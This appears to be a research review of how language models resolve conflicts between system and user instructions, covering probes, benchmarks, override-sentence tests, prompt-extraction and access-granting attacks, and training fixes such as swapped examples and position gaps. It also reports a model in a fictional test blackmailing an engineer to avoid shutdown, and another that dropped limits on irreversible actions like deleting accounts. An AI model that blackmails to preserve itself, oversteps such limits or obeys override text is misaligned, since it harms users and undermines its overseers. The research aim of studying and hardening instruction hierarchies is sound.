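Even where the user role helps, the benefit may have little to do with the user as a person. In *Position, Role or Label?*, when the user's own line conflicted with a saved note, which is also sent as a user message, models followed each about equally often in most settings. User lines beat tool results in most settings, as developers intend. But models also followed a user's line more often than the same line from a tool when nothing contradicted either, by up to 25 points, so part of that advantage doesn't come from precedence.

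### Authority expressed in words

Geng and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a conflict, these models followed a constraint in 75 to 91% of cases. When a system constraint conflicted with a user constraint, they followed the system constraint in only 10 to 46% of cases, averaged over several versions of the prompts. Models that neglect the system role can still respond strongly to other signs of authority.

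Geng and colleagues then used social status to indicate which constraint had priority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes these prompts as placing both constraints in the user message and attributing them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. Geng and colleagues found that these cues influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that models learn such social rankings in pretraining.

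That explanation is plausible because ordinary writing often shows a CEO's instructions outranking an intern's, while role markers themselves don't suggest rank. A model could therefore be good at ranking sources without having learned that the system marker indicates a senior one.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the roles, though, because the social cues compete within one message, while the system and user instructions are in separate messages. If the senior source came first more often than second, its authority would also look stronger than it is, since the first line in a message usually has an advantage. A fairer test would put each source in its own message and have each come first equally often.

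In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, an explicit statement of which constraint takes priority worked about as well in the user message as in the system message. When the researchers also numbered the constraints, the statement worked better in the user message for all six models, though by only a point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could again be recency, since the user message came later, but the statement gained no visible authority from being in the system message.

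### What a probe can read

Researchers have also looked inside these models for signs of how they handle a conflict. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, and predicts something about its behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. The best probe predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing would score 0.5.)

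Much of that accuracy was possible from the prompts alone. A classifier given only the constraint pair, the wordings and the assignment scored 0.80, because the system message reliably wins some conflicts and loses others. The activations added 17 points. Probes reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, with similar gains over prompt-only prediction.

So a probe can predict which instruction the model will follow before it writes the first word, even in a model that mostly follows the user. As the researchers point out, any model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must represent the difference somewhere. A probe can detect that difference without showing what determined the choice, so its success doesn't mean that the model has a rule favouring the system and fails to apply it.

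If a single general signal for "system wins" existed, a probe trained on one category of constraint might work on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, such probes averaged 0.50 on other categories, no better than guessing, and 0.68 on their own. This poor transfer between categories is weak evidence of whether a model favours the system, because the figures for gpt-oss-20b were similar, 0.56 and 0.65, although the system role clearly helps that model.

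Changing the model's activations can also change which instruction it follows. For four conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the directions that separate the two outcomes and added the result to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 12. The share of coherent replies that followed the system rose from 13% to 53%, though it barely changed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment. Some apparent successes were also doubtful. When the system instruction was to use the present tense and the user instruction was to use the past, one steered reply used the future tense, and the checking program counted it as following the system. The direction that best separated the outcomes across all four conflicts raised the share to only 16%, so a direction can predict the model's choice well and still have little effect on it.

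Zeng studied the same Llama model with 120,000 conflict prompts. His probes also predicted the outcome well, and the directions they used for conflicts between system and user instructions had almost nothing in common with those for social conflicts. He didn't compare the probes with a classifier given only the prompt's features, so they may have succeeded partly by detecting which constraints were in conflict.

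He also measured how much the tokens of each constraint contributed, through attention, to the score of the first token in the reply. If $C_S$ is the total contribution of the system constraint and $C_U$ that of the user constraint, their shares are

$$\frac{C_S}{C_S + C_U} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C_U}{C_S + C_U}$$

The system's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When a majority backed one constraint, that constraint's share was at least as large as the minority's in 71%. The system's share is larger exactly when $|C_S|$ is larger than $|C_U|$, so the comparison measures the size of each contribution and ignores whether it made the token more or less likely.

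The two contributions had opposite signs in 25.6% of system and user conflicts, compared with 16.4% of majority and minority conflicts. (The conference abstract, *Who is In Charge?*, gives 17% for system and user conflicts.) Zeng takes opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected the conflict, and the abstract concludes that the model "lacks a stable rule to prefer the system". Llama-3.1-8B's low compliance supports that conclusion, but opposite signs don't show that the model detected the conflict. If one instruction asks for English and the other for French, their tokens could affect the score of "Bonjour" in opposite directions even if no part of the model compared the two instructions.

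Written replies are better evidence that models sometimes detect the conflict. In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the conflict in 16% of cases, and in half of those it still followed only the user. GPT-4o acknowledged it in 12%, and then almost never followed only the user, though it often satisfied neither constraint. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o's training on the instruction hierarchy. Detecting a conflict is therefore a separate ability from knowing which side should win, since Llama-3.1-8B can do the first without reliably showing the second.

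### How far a separate preference is established

The strongest evidence that a model prefers user messages for reasons other than recency comes from Qwen 3. It is often more likely to follow an instruction in the user role, even when the instruction comes last and the tool definitions are elsewhere. The role has a smaller effect than position, and its effect varies with the model's size and whether the model reasons before answering.

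Llama-3.1-8B follows the user far more often, but the tests on it don't separate the effect of the role from that of the message boundary. It may follow the user because of the role, because the message comes later, or both. Researchers could find out by repeating the Qwen 3 comparison on Llama, with the operator's line in either role and everything else unchanged.

The evidence for any particular cause is weaker. Qwen 3's preference for the user role could come from generic system messages, user messages that predict more of the reply, raters who overlook the operator, or conflicts in the training data that happened to be resolved in the user's favor. The results for gpt-oss and the larger Gemma 4 models show that the chat format doesn't force a model to follow the user.

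## Whether stated rules or role markers can supply the missing information

If a model's only evidence is conversations in which the system and user instructions agree, it cannot learn which takes precedence. In practice, it may have other evidence, because an operator can state the order of precedence in the prompt, and a developer can describe it in training documents or mark each role more clearly in the input.

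### Stating the order in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the system message, such as "If the user contradicts these instructions, follow these instructions." A capable model can understand that sentence, but whether it obeys may depend on the precedence rule it already has. Suppose the operator asks for French and adds that the system message takes precedence, while the user asks for English. The added sentence requires a French reply, but a model that firmly follows the rule "user wins" would start out replying in English, ignoring both the added sentence and the request it was meant to protect.

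A model without a firm rule might behave differently. The operator's sentence is the only instruction about precedence, so the model has no reason to reject it.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such a statement. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, including following formatting rules, translating text, guarding a password and using tools. Each task comes in three versions: all the instructions in one user message, compatible instructions from different sources, and conflicting instructions from different sources. Programs score how well the reply carries out the highest-ranking instruction. The table gives the average scores of five of the 13 models, all from 2024.

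| Model | One user message | Compatible | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Qwen-2-72B and Mistral Large are less than a point apart on compatible instructions and 18 points apart on conflicting ones. A developer who tested them only on compatible instructions would have had no warning of the difference. (Some of the conflicts involve tool outputs, so the last column isn't purely a measure of system against user.)

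The researchers then added a paragraph to the start of the system message, telling the model to prioritize the system message, then the user's current message, then the conversation history and tool outputs. The paragraph made little difference. Llama-3.1-70B's average score on conflicts rose from 14.0 to 17.1. GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on language tasks and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tool use. Mistral Large fell by three points on formatting rules and gained about one on tool use.

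We would expect these results if the models already favoured the user and ignored the paragraph for that reason. But the models may also have had trouble applying a general statement about priority to a particular pair of instructions, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Other results from the benchmark show that the current user message strongly influenced the models. In one task, the system message set formatting rules for a conversation with two user turns. When nothing contradicted the rules, the models averaged 79.6. The average fell to 68.9 and then 59.5 as more of the first turn contradicted the system message, and to 17.7 when the current user message contradicted it too. By contrast, when the formatting rules were in the current user message and the first turn contradicted them, the models averaged 84.2, close to the 85.9 they scored with a single message.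 Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training on conversations in which users change their requests, which is also one of the explanations for recency.

Strict wording also affected the scores. A strict instruction might tell the model to output a translation and nothing else. On text-generation tasks, the models averaged 28.3 when both instructions were mild. Making only the higher-ranking instruction strict raised the average to 50.6, and making only the lower-ranking one strict reduced it to 10.4. The models gave weight to how strictly an instruction was worded, regardless of its rank. Strict wording can also sharpen a conflict, because doing both tasks no longer satisfies both instructions, but that alone wouldn't explain why the score rose in one case and fell in the other.

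### Priorities written as numbers

Newer models can apply a stated priority much better, at least when each instruction comes with its rank. In one experiment, *Position, Role or Label?* tested models on two conflicting instructions, each with a priority from 1 to 6, under a system-message rule that the lower number takes precedence. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed the rule 75.67% of the time without written reasoning and 95.44% with it. The smallest Qwen models without reasoning obeyed it about 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from choosing at random.

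Reasoning seems to help the largest model apply a rule that it has been given, but not to supply one that is missing. When the operator's line came first in the system message and the prompt stated no priority, reasoning reduced that model's rate of following the operator by about 5 points. It also reduced the rate in most other sizes of Qwen 3.5, though it raised it in most sizes of Qwen 3. (The models also used different sampling settings with and without reasoning, which may account for some of these changes.)

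Even with a stated rule and only two priorities to compare, no model obeyed the rule in at least 95% of usable replies (those that weren't cut off or otherwise faulty). The largest Qwen 3.5 model with reasoning did so in 79%. We calculate that about 4% of its usable replies followed the instruction with the wrong priority, while about 17% followed neither instruction or gave no clear answer. Most of its failures are therefore weak evidence of how well it understood the ranking, because it didn't clearly follow either instruction.

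The numbers made the task easier than the one an operator usually faces, because the model could read each instruction's rank in the text next to it. To apply the rule "the system message wins", a model has to connect the word "system" to the markers around a message. The stronger results could come from this difference or from newer models, so they don't refute the finding from IHEval. Testing the same 2026 models with a rule stated in terms of roles would show which matters more.

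*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a rule that names sources instead of numbers. In its tests, an agent's saved memory of a user conflicts with a "skill", a document that explains how to do a task. The researchers put a sentence giving the skill absolute precedence at the top of the system context, then measured how often the models followed the skill. GPT-OSS did so in 97 to 100% of conflicts about facts, formats and procedures. Llama-70B's rate for formats rose from 32% to 83%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate also rose for formats, from 39% to 65%, but fell from 52% to 41% for facts and from 48% to 36% for procedures.

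The paper calls such a directive "a bias, not a guarantee". That seems to fit the smaller model's uneven results, although its two drops may be chance. The uncertainty interval for Llama-70B's original score on formats ran from 20% to 49%. If the other tests were of similar size, a change of 11 or 12 points could be due to chance.

The directive was meant to settle conflicts over configuration, but one model also applied it to permissions. The model had usually refused to take irreversible actions that the user's saved memory forbade, such as deleting accounts, but it stopped respecting those limits once the directive was added.

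A stated rule can therefore give a model information that its training conversations lacked. But adding the rule to those conversations wouldn't change what they teach. If a developer put "the system message wins" at the top of every conversation where the system and user instructions agree, the right replies would stay the same. The rule would never help the model predict them, so the model could learn to ignore it.

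### Describing the order in training text

Training text can include the rule that system messages outrank user messages, so a model can be exposed to it before any operator writes a prompt. Recent models have probably been trained on such text, since OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and researchers have written many papers on the instruction hierarchy. The Qwen 3.5 models still followed a later line over the system message in most conflicts, so if their training text included the rule, that wasn't enough to make them follow it consistently.

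A description of the hierarchy can make an ideal learner favour "system wins", but one or two contrary examples could undo that effect. Suppose reading the description raises the learner's odds on "system wins" to 9 to 1. Conversations in which the system and user instructions agree would leave the odds unchanged. But if each conflict that the user wins is 9 times as likely under "user wins" as under "system wins", one such conflict brings the odds back to even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of "user wins".

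The dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues had a similar outcome: documents about a charter determined how a model chose crews until a few contrary examples reversed its behaviour. But many of those documents also showed dispatchers following the charter, so the main result doesn't establish what a description can do alone.

In a closer test, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the whole charter, rather than on unrelated text, raised adherence to the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. When the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated those two clauses with descriptions of the same total length, the gains shrank in both models. Descriptions had some effect, but far too little for a developer to rely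 on. Even in this test, the models had seen demonstrations of the other five clauses.

A model's answers about a rule are also a poor guide to whether it will follow the rule. After the contrary examples, the charter model rarely followed the charter, but its chat answers still showed knowledge of the clauses and endorsed them about as often as before. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew. So a chat model might correctly answer that the operator outranks the user and still follow the user.

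Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a more encouraging result from Anthropic. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a fictional test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the effect extended to a situation outside the training text. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

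This doesn't isolate the effect of description either, because a story about an AI behaving well is a kind of demonstration. Blackmail also differs from instruction priority because pretraining probably gives a model many reasons to treat blackmail as wrong, and the documents could build on them. Pretraining gives it much less basis for choosing between the operator's language and the user's when it replies. Neither Baines and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on a description of the system-over-user order and then tested it on conflicts between system and user instructions.

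The Anthropic experiments also suggest how compatible conversations could carry information about precedence. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model could have misbehaved but didn't. This reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the transcripts with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but the second set included more of its reasons for doing so.

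A developer could similarly include a statement of precedence in a training reply. Suppose the operator asks for French, the user asks for a summary, and the reply begins, "This service answers in French, even if you ask for English." The instructions are compatible, and the rest of the reply is a French summary. But a model that followed "user wins" would be unlikely to write that opening, so the example favours "system wins". The identifiability argument relies on the assumption that a model's choice among the permitted replies doesn't depend on its precedence rule, which is false here. It would also be false if the user asked whose instructions the model would follow in a conflict and the reply was "the operator's".

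Compatible conversations therefore cannot teach a model which instruction takes precedence if the replies only carry out the instructions. If the text also discusses the precedence rule, the examples can distinguish it from other rules, although the model might learn only to talk about precedence. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the contents of the constitution better than question-and-answer chats containing the same information, which is a reason to prefer documents for teaching the rule. Their experiments did not test whether either format would change a model's behaviour when a user contradicts an operator.

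### Marking roles more strongly

Because ordinary role markers appear only at the edges of a message, the network has to carry their information to the words in between. A *segment embedding* attaches the role to every token directly. If $e(t_j)$ is the vector that represents token $t_j$, and $r$ is a learned vector for each role, the model receives

$$h_j = e(t_j) + r(\text{role}_j)$$

Every token from the operator then includes the system vector, and every token from the user includes the user vector. (Another method leaves a gap in the position numbers between the operator's text and the user's.) The vectors could prevent some confusions. For example, if a user typed text that imitates a system message, each token would still include the user vector.

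The role vectors make the system and user roles easier to tell apart, but they don't rank them. Swapping the two vectors between the same two instructions would leave the instructions just as easy to tell apart, and still wouldn't show which one takes precedence.

| Text with vector A | Text with vector B | Reply if A outranks B | Reply if B outranks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in French" | "Summarise this" | French summary | French summary |
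| "Summarise this" | "Answer in French" | French summary | French summary |
| "Answer in French" | "Answer in English" | French | English |
| "Answer in English" | "Answer in French" | English | French |

In the first two rows, the right reply is the same regardless of which text has which vector or which vector ranks higher. The reply depends on the ranking only in the conflicts. Training on compatible conversations therefore doesn't teach the model to treat A as senior to B, however large or distinct the vectors are. A new vector also starts with no meaning, whereas a written label such as "operator policy" at least has associations from pretraining.

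Some roles, however, differ in more than rank. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts with one slot for instructions and another for data that the model should process without obeying. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text that ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. The task and the request are compatible, since a reply could easily do both, but the model should ignore the request. If its reply contains the word "murder", it has probably obeyed. The model should answer the same request when it appears in the instruction slot.

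Compatible examples can teach a model to treat data differently from instructions. Data have no authority, so swapping the contents of the data and instruction slots changes the correct reply even when nothing conflicts. User messages do have authority, and the model should obey them whenever they are compatible with the system message. Compatible examples can therefore teach a model to obey both roles, but not which one takes precedence.

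The measure that Zverev and colleagues propose also shows the difference between separating two roles and ranking them. They define a model's separation as

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $g$ gives the model's distribution of replies for a given instruction slot and data slot, $s$ is the task, $d$ is the data, and $x$ is an extra request. $D$ measures how much the replies change when the request moves from one slot to the other. A model that obeyed requests only in the data slot would also score high, even though it had the roles backwards. The practical version of the score excludes such a model by counting only cases where the model obeys the request in the instruction slot and ignores it in the data slot, a direction the researchers had to choose themselves.

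"Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?" tested models on 9,160 examples and found that none separated the two well. Prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful, so this problem alone may be reason enough to develop better role markers.

Results from existing chat models also show that telling roles apart doesn't determine which one takes precedence. In comparisons by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the system message helped the operator's constraint prevail in only some models. When Zeng strengthened a signal in a model's activations, using directions derived from conflicts between social cues, the model became better at following instructions from any role, so neither role gained an advantage.

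Stronger markers could help once the training data include conflicts. Suppose the system message wins every conflict in training but also always comes first. In the linear example, role and position at equal scales would each contribute half, so a system message placed after the user's would tie with it. If a segment embedding doubled the scale of the role cue, role would contribute 0.8 and position 0.2, and the late system message would win. But if the user won every conflict in the training data, the same doubling would strengthen the preference for the user just as much.

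## Why conflict examples can leave the rule ambiguous

Suppose a developer adds thousands of conflicts to the training data, and the reply follows the system message in every one. The rule "user wins" now fits the data badly. But the winning instruction usually differs from the losing one in more than its role. If it always has some other feature that the losing one lacks, a model can learn to follow the instruction with that feature, and this rule fits the data as well as "system wins" does.

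Ordinary conflict data are likely to contain three such features. The system message always comes first, so "first message wins" fits as well as "system wins", as it did in the four-rule table. Operators also write about format, confidentiality and scope, while users ask for summaries, code and advice, so a model could learn to obey whichever text sounds like a policy. Finally, text that tries to override other instructions appears only in user messages, because developers write many of their conflicts to imitate users attacking an application. A model could learn to disregard any such text, whoever wrote it.

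Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found models relying on a version of each. They used GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024 or earlier. Their percentages don't tell us how current models would score, but training data can still mislead a model in the same ways.

### The same override in either message

The researchers first tuned GPT-3.5 on conflict data they built on the framework of Wallace and colleagues. They then wrote system messages for ten fields, such as finance and law, each telling the model to refuse a certain kind of request, which the user always made. They also added a sentence telling the model to drop its constraints, placing it in the user's message in one version and at the end of the system message in the other. The table shows how often the model refused the request.

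| GPT-3.5 | Override in user message | Override in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After the extra tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

An operator can lift its own constraints, so a model that relied on role would refuse in the first version and comply in the second. The gap between the two versions was 26 points for GPT-3.5 before the extra tuning and 0.6 points after it. The tuned model seems to have learned to refuse requests accompanied by this kind of sentence.

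A standard security test would have missed the change, because it puts overriding text only in user messages. With the text there, the model scored 100% before tuning and 99.8% after. When the test data share a pattern with the training data, a high score can't show whether the model uses the message's role or the pattern.

The second version of the test is a little unfair, though, because its system message contradicts itself. The WhoWins results showed that models tend to obey the first of two conflicting lines in a message. That tendency could explain why even the original model refused 74% of the time, and also part of the rise to 99.2%, if tuning made the model favor the first line more strongly.

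Other evidence also shows that words common in attacks can act as a cue, but it is stronger for separate filter programs than for chat models. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed such words from 113 harmless prompts. Five filters then flagged fewer of the prompts, with drops of between 1 and 30 percentage points. Among chat models, an untuned Llama 3 rejected 8 of the 113 prompts (7%) with the words in place, and two versions tuned against attacks rejected 14 (12%) and 18 (16%). One tuned version of a Mistral model rejected none.

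### Swapping the contents of the two roles

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn roles without seeing any attacks in training. They generated about 2,300 examples from 50 system instructions, with user messages that could be read either as input for the system's task or as separate requests. For instance, the system instruction might be to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", and a model that speculates about immortality has followed the user message instead of the system instruction.

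They trained Llama-3-8B on these examples and tested it on attacks unlike anything in the training set. Three groups of attacks were designed to make the model reveal its system message, and a fourth to make it grant access without the right password. The tuned model did far better than the original, but it still failed two thirds of the time on two of the four groups.

In one failure, the system message asked the model to check for a password, the user asked for a grammar check, and the model checked the grammar. Grammar checking resembled tasks that had appeared in system messages during training, so the model may have treated the request as an instruction because of the kind of task it was, regardless of which message it came from.

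To test this, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data and changed nothing else. In the example above, the question about living forever would become the system message and the classification task the user message. A model that relied on role should then answer the question. The tuned model's outputs stayed largely the same.

They don't give a figure for "largely", and the swapped prompts are odd. Someone who saw a bare question followed by an instruction to classify questions might well classify the question. But the researchers also added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that followed whatever was now in the system message, and the scores on attacks rose sharply. The last column of the table shows the effect. (The column before it belongs to a different remedy, described below.)

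| Attacks resisted by Llama-3-8B | Original model | Tuned | Tuned, with position gap | Tuned, with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, first group | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Disclosure, second group | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Disclosure, third group | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Granting access | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

Swapping the contents rules out much more than task type. Take any two conflicting texts, $a$ and $b$. In one example $a$ is the system message and the reply obeys $a$, and in the other $b$ is the system message and the reply obeys $b$. A model that looks only at what the texts say has no way to tell the examples apart, so it must follow $a$ with the same probability $P$ in both. Its average loss on the choice between them is then

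$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln P + \ln(1-P)\big] \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A model that chooses between the instructions by content alone can do no better than chance, whether it uses the kind of task, the topic, the length, the language or how official the text sounds. A model that chooses by role can bring the same loss close to zero, so training now pushes strongly against every rule based on content alone.

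The swapped examples also enlarged the training set, and the published comparison has no control with the same number of additional unswapped examples. More unswapped examples might have raised the scores too, but it's hard to see why they would have nearly tripled one of them, since a model could fit those examples with a rule that failed on these attacks.

### Closeness to the start

The system message comes first in both versions of a swapped example. A model can therefore fit every such example by obeying whichever instruction it reads first, and the next experiment suggests that Llama-3-8B did something like this.

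Operators often begin a system message with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before stating the task. Wang and colleagues inserted such sentences before the key instruction. The sentences were in the system message and contradicted nothing, so they shouldn't have affected which message the model followed. But on a test where the user's text is designed to make the reply begin with a chosen word, the model's success fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences reduced success much less when they came after the key instruction.

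The inserted sentences changed both the content of the prompt and the distance of the key instruction from the start. To test the effect of distance alone, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead. In a third version, they left the text unchanged and only raised the position numbers of the key instruction. In both cases, the model gradually stopped treating the system's task as an instruction when the distance grew.

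The first inserted sentences had an abrupt effect, whereas the blank tokens had a gradual one, so distance probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model gave special status only to the opening words. On this account, when those words were a general remark, the model followed the remark, which contained no instruction about the user's text, and then gave the key instruction and the user's instruction equal weight.

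They guess that pretraining makes the first tokens of a text especially easy for a model to mark, while role markers are rarer in pretraining data and so provide a weaker signal. This fits the earlier account of cue availability, but the experiments don't test it directly.

Other training data have instead taught models to distrust text that comes late in the prompt. The defences that Li and colleagues tested are trained largely on examples in which the attack comes late. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model with one of these defences refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the model without it. In a chat with the usual layout, where the system message comes first, a model that distrusts later text would appear to be giving the system message precedence.

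### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to change how the input marks roles. A transformer receives a position number for each token, normally 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, adds a fixed gap $d$ to the number of every user token:

$$p_j = \begin{cases} j & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system message} \\ j + d & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the user message} \end{cases}$$

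If the last system token is number 8 and $d$ is 512, the first user token becomes number 521 instead of 9. Llama and Gemma models use these numbers to work out how far apart two tokens are. The gap adds 512 to the distance between any system token and any user token but leaves distances within each message unchanged, so the model can still read each message normally. The researchers then fine-tune the model with this gap in place so that it can learn to use it. They tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and chose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma on the original data.

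Without any swapped examples, the gap raised Llama's score from 33% to 62% on the third group of disclosure attacks, but only from 33% to 37% on the access attacks. Llama's score on the first group fell by five points. Gemma improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50% on the same two difficult groups. Training the ordinary role markers more intensively changed Llama's scores by at most three points.

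Swapped examples worked much better than the gap against the shortcut based on task type, at least in Llama. The gap helped more against the shortcut based on closeness to the start. Among models trained with swapped examples and tested with sentences inserted before the key instruction, those with the gap resisted every group of attacks better than those without it. They also did better than models trained on additional examples with inserted sentences, although those examples reduced the problem.

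The gap did little harm in the checks that Wang and colleagues ran. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password entries was 98% with standard tuning and 96 or 97% with the gap. On 500 general prompts, the model's replies were not noticeably further from the original model's with the gap than with standard tuning.

The gap may not work as well in a chat application. With $d = 512$, any two tokens in different messages are at least 513 positions apart. If both messages are short, no two tokens in the same message are that far apart, so the distance alone is enough to identify a change of role. In a system message of 2,000 tokens, many pairs within the message are just as far apart, so the distance is a less distinctive signal. The method also covers only one system message followed by one user message, and would need a rule for numbering positions in a conversation with many turns.

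A more basic problem is that the gap still doesn't separate role from order. The system message came first in all of these experiments, so user tokens always had higher position numbers, and a model could learn to obey the text with the low ones. Wang and colleagues count relative order as a legitimate signal of role, which makes sense for an application that always puts the system message first. But if a system message came after the user's, a model that had learned to obey low numbers would obey the user.

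The role vectors described in the previous section don't have this weakness, because they depend on the text's role rather than its position. The code in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) has one vector each for system, user, data and output text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to five levels of authority in Llama-3.1-8B without changing the position numbers. Such vectors should make a rule based on role easier to learn in any layout. But if the training conflicts all have the same layout, a rule based on order still fits them.

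Wang and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma also come from a setting in which user messages are only data. They chose this setting because, when users may give instructions, a model that obeys the wrong message might have confused the roles or failed to notice the conflict, and the test result would be the same either way. But in their setting, a model that never obeyed users would get a perfect score on the attacks. A score of 96% therefore shows that the model kept to the system's task, but not that it would follow a user's compatible request and ignore only a conflicting one.

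### Does the patching ever end?

Wang and colleagues argue that repairing the data one shortcut at a time is "fundamentally limited", since new shortcuts will probably emerge in any training set. Their experience partly supports this, because after they fixed a shortcut based on task type, they found another based on closeness to the start of the input.

The linear model from earlier shows how one repair can even make another shortcut worse. Let texts A and B conflict, and give the model three cues, each $+1$ if it points to A and $-1$ if it points to B. The role cue $r$ points to the text in the system message, the order cue $o$ to the text that comes first, and the content cue $c$ to the text that sounds like a policy. The model follows A if the score

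$$f = w_r\,r + w_o\,o + w_c\,c$$

is positive. If all three cues always agree in training, the smallest-norm fit gives each a weight of one third. A system message that comes last but sounds like a policy then scores $\tfrac13 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, and wins.

Swapped examples force $w_c$ to zero, and the other two weights rise to one half each. The late system message now scores $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, a tie. Removing one shortcut made the model rely more on the other. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) describes how this can happen in image recognition and proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once.

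In the linear model, the cycle ends quickly. Once the data include conflicts in which the system message comes last and still takes precedence, $w_o$ must also be zero, leaving role as the only cue. Real networks have far more than three cues, and cues can combine. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a small example from review classification. The training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and will then have trouble with "not very good".

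Conflict examples could also fit more than one rule. Suppose the system message comes first in every conflict about format and last in every conflict about tools. Over the whole data set it comes first half the time, so order alone doesn't predict which message to obey. But a model could still fit every example by obeying the first message about format and the last message about tools.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing every combination of features leaves a model nothing to learn. This is a serious problem for language in general, because features that mislead a model in one sentence carry real meaning in another, but it applies much less to precedence. The developer knows which feature should decide a conflict and writes the role markers, so they can balance everything else against the role and keep the role predictive. Swapping the contents of the two roles does this for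 all content-based rules at once, without anyone having to list them, so the claim that patching never ends is too pessimistic here.

The claim is still correct in a narrower sense. No finite set of examples covers every length of conversation, number of messages and type of application, so a model might use the role in situations like those in training but rely on something else elsewhere. Better role signals don't remove this problem either. Wang and colleagues tested the position gap against the two shortcuts they already knew about, and there may be a third that it doesn't prevent.

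Results from newer models suggest that swapping instructions between roles may help. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* uses 9,544 training pairs made by placing text-processing instructions in both roles, so the kind of task doesn't reveal which instruction takes precedence. Training on these pairs raised the average share of performance that a model keeps when a conflict appears by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma4-12B, on four benchmarks whose conflicts were unlike those in training. We can't attribute the gains to swapping alone, because the study didn't include a version of the same data with each instruction confined to one role.

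We also can't tell whether those models learned "system wins" or "first message wins", because the system message came first in every training pair. Much of the testing has the same limitation. *Position, Role or Label?* lists two of the four benchmarks, IHEval and IH-Benchmark, as not presenting the same instructions in both orders. A developer would have to change Qwen 3.5's chat template before trying the other order.

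## Conflict examples designed to single out the system rule

A training set singles out the system rule only if every rival rule produces the wrong reply for at least one example in the set. No single kind of example excludes every rival. The table uses the French reading service to show which rules each kind excludes.

| System and user messages | Right reply | Rules that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
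| Operator asks for French, user asks for a summary | French summary | "Ignore the user", "always refuse" |
| Operator asks for French, user asks for a summary in English | French summary | "User wins", "latest message wins" |
| Operator asks for English, user asks for a summary in French | English summary | "French wins", which fits the row above |
| Either conflict, with the system message last | Summary in the operator's language | "First message wins" |
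| Operator asks for French and tells the model to disregard other requests about language, user asks for a summary in English | French summary | "Disregard any text that tries to override another" |

The training sets that researchers have described since 2024 mostly contain two or three of these kinds.

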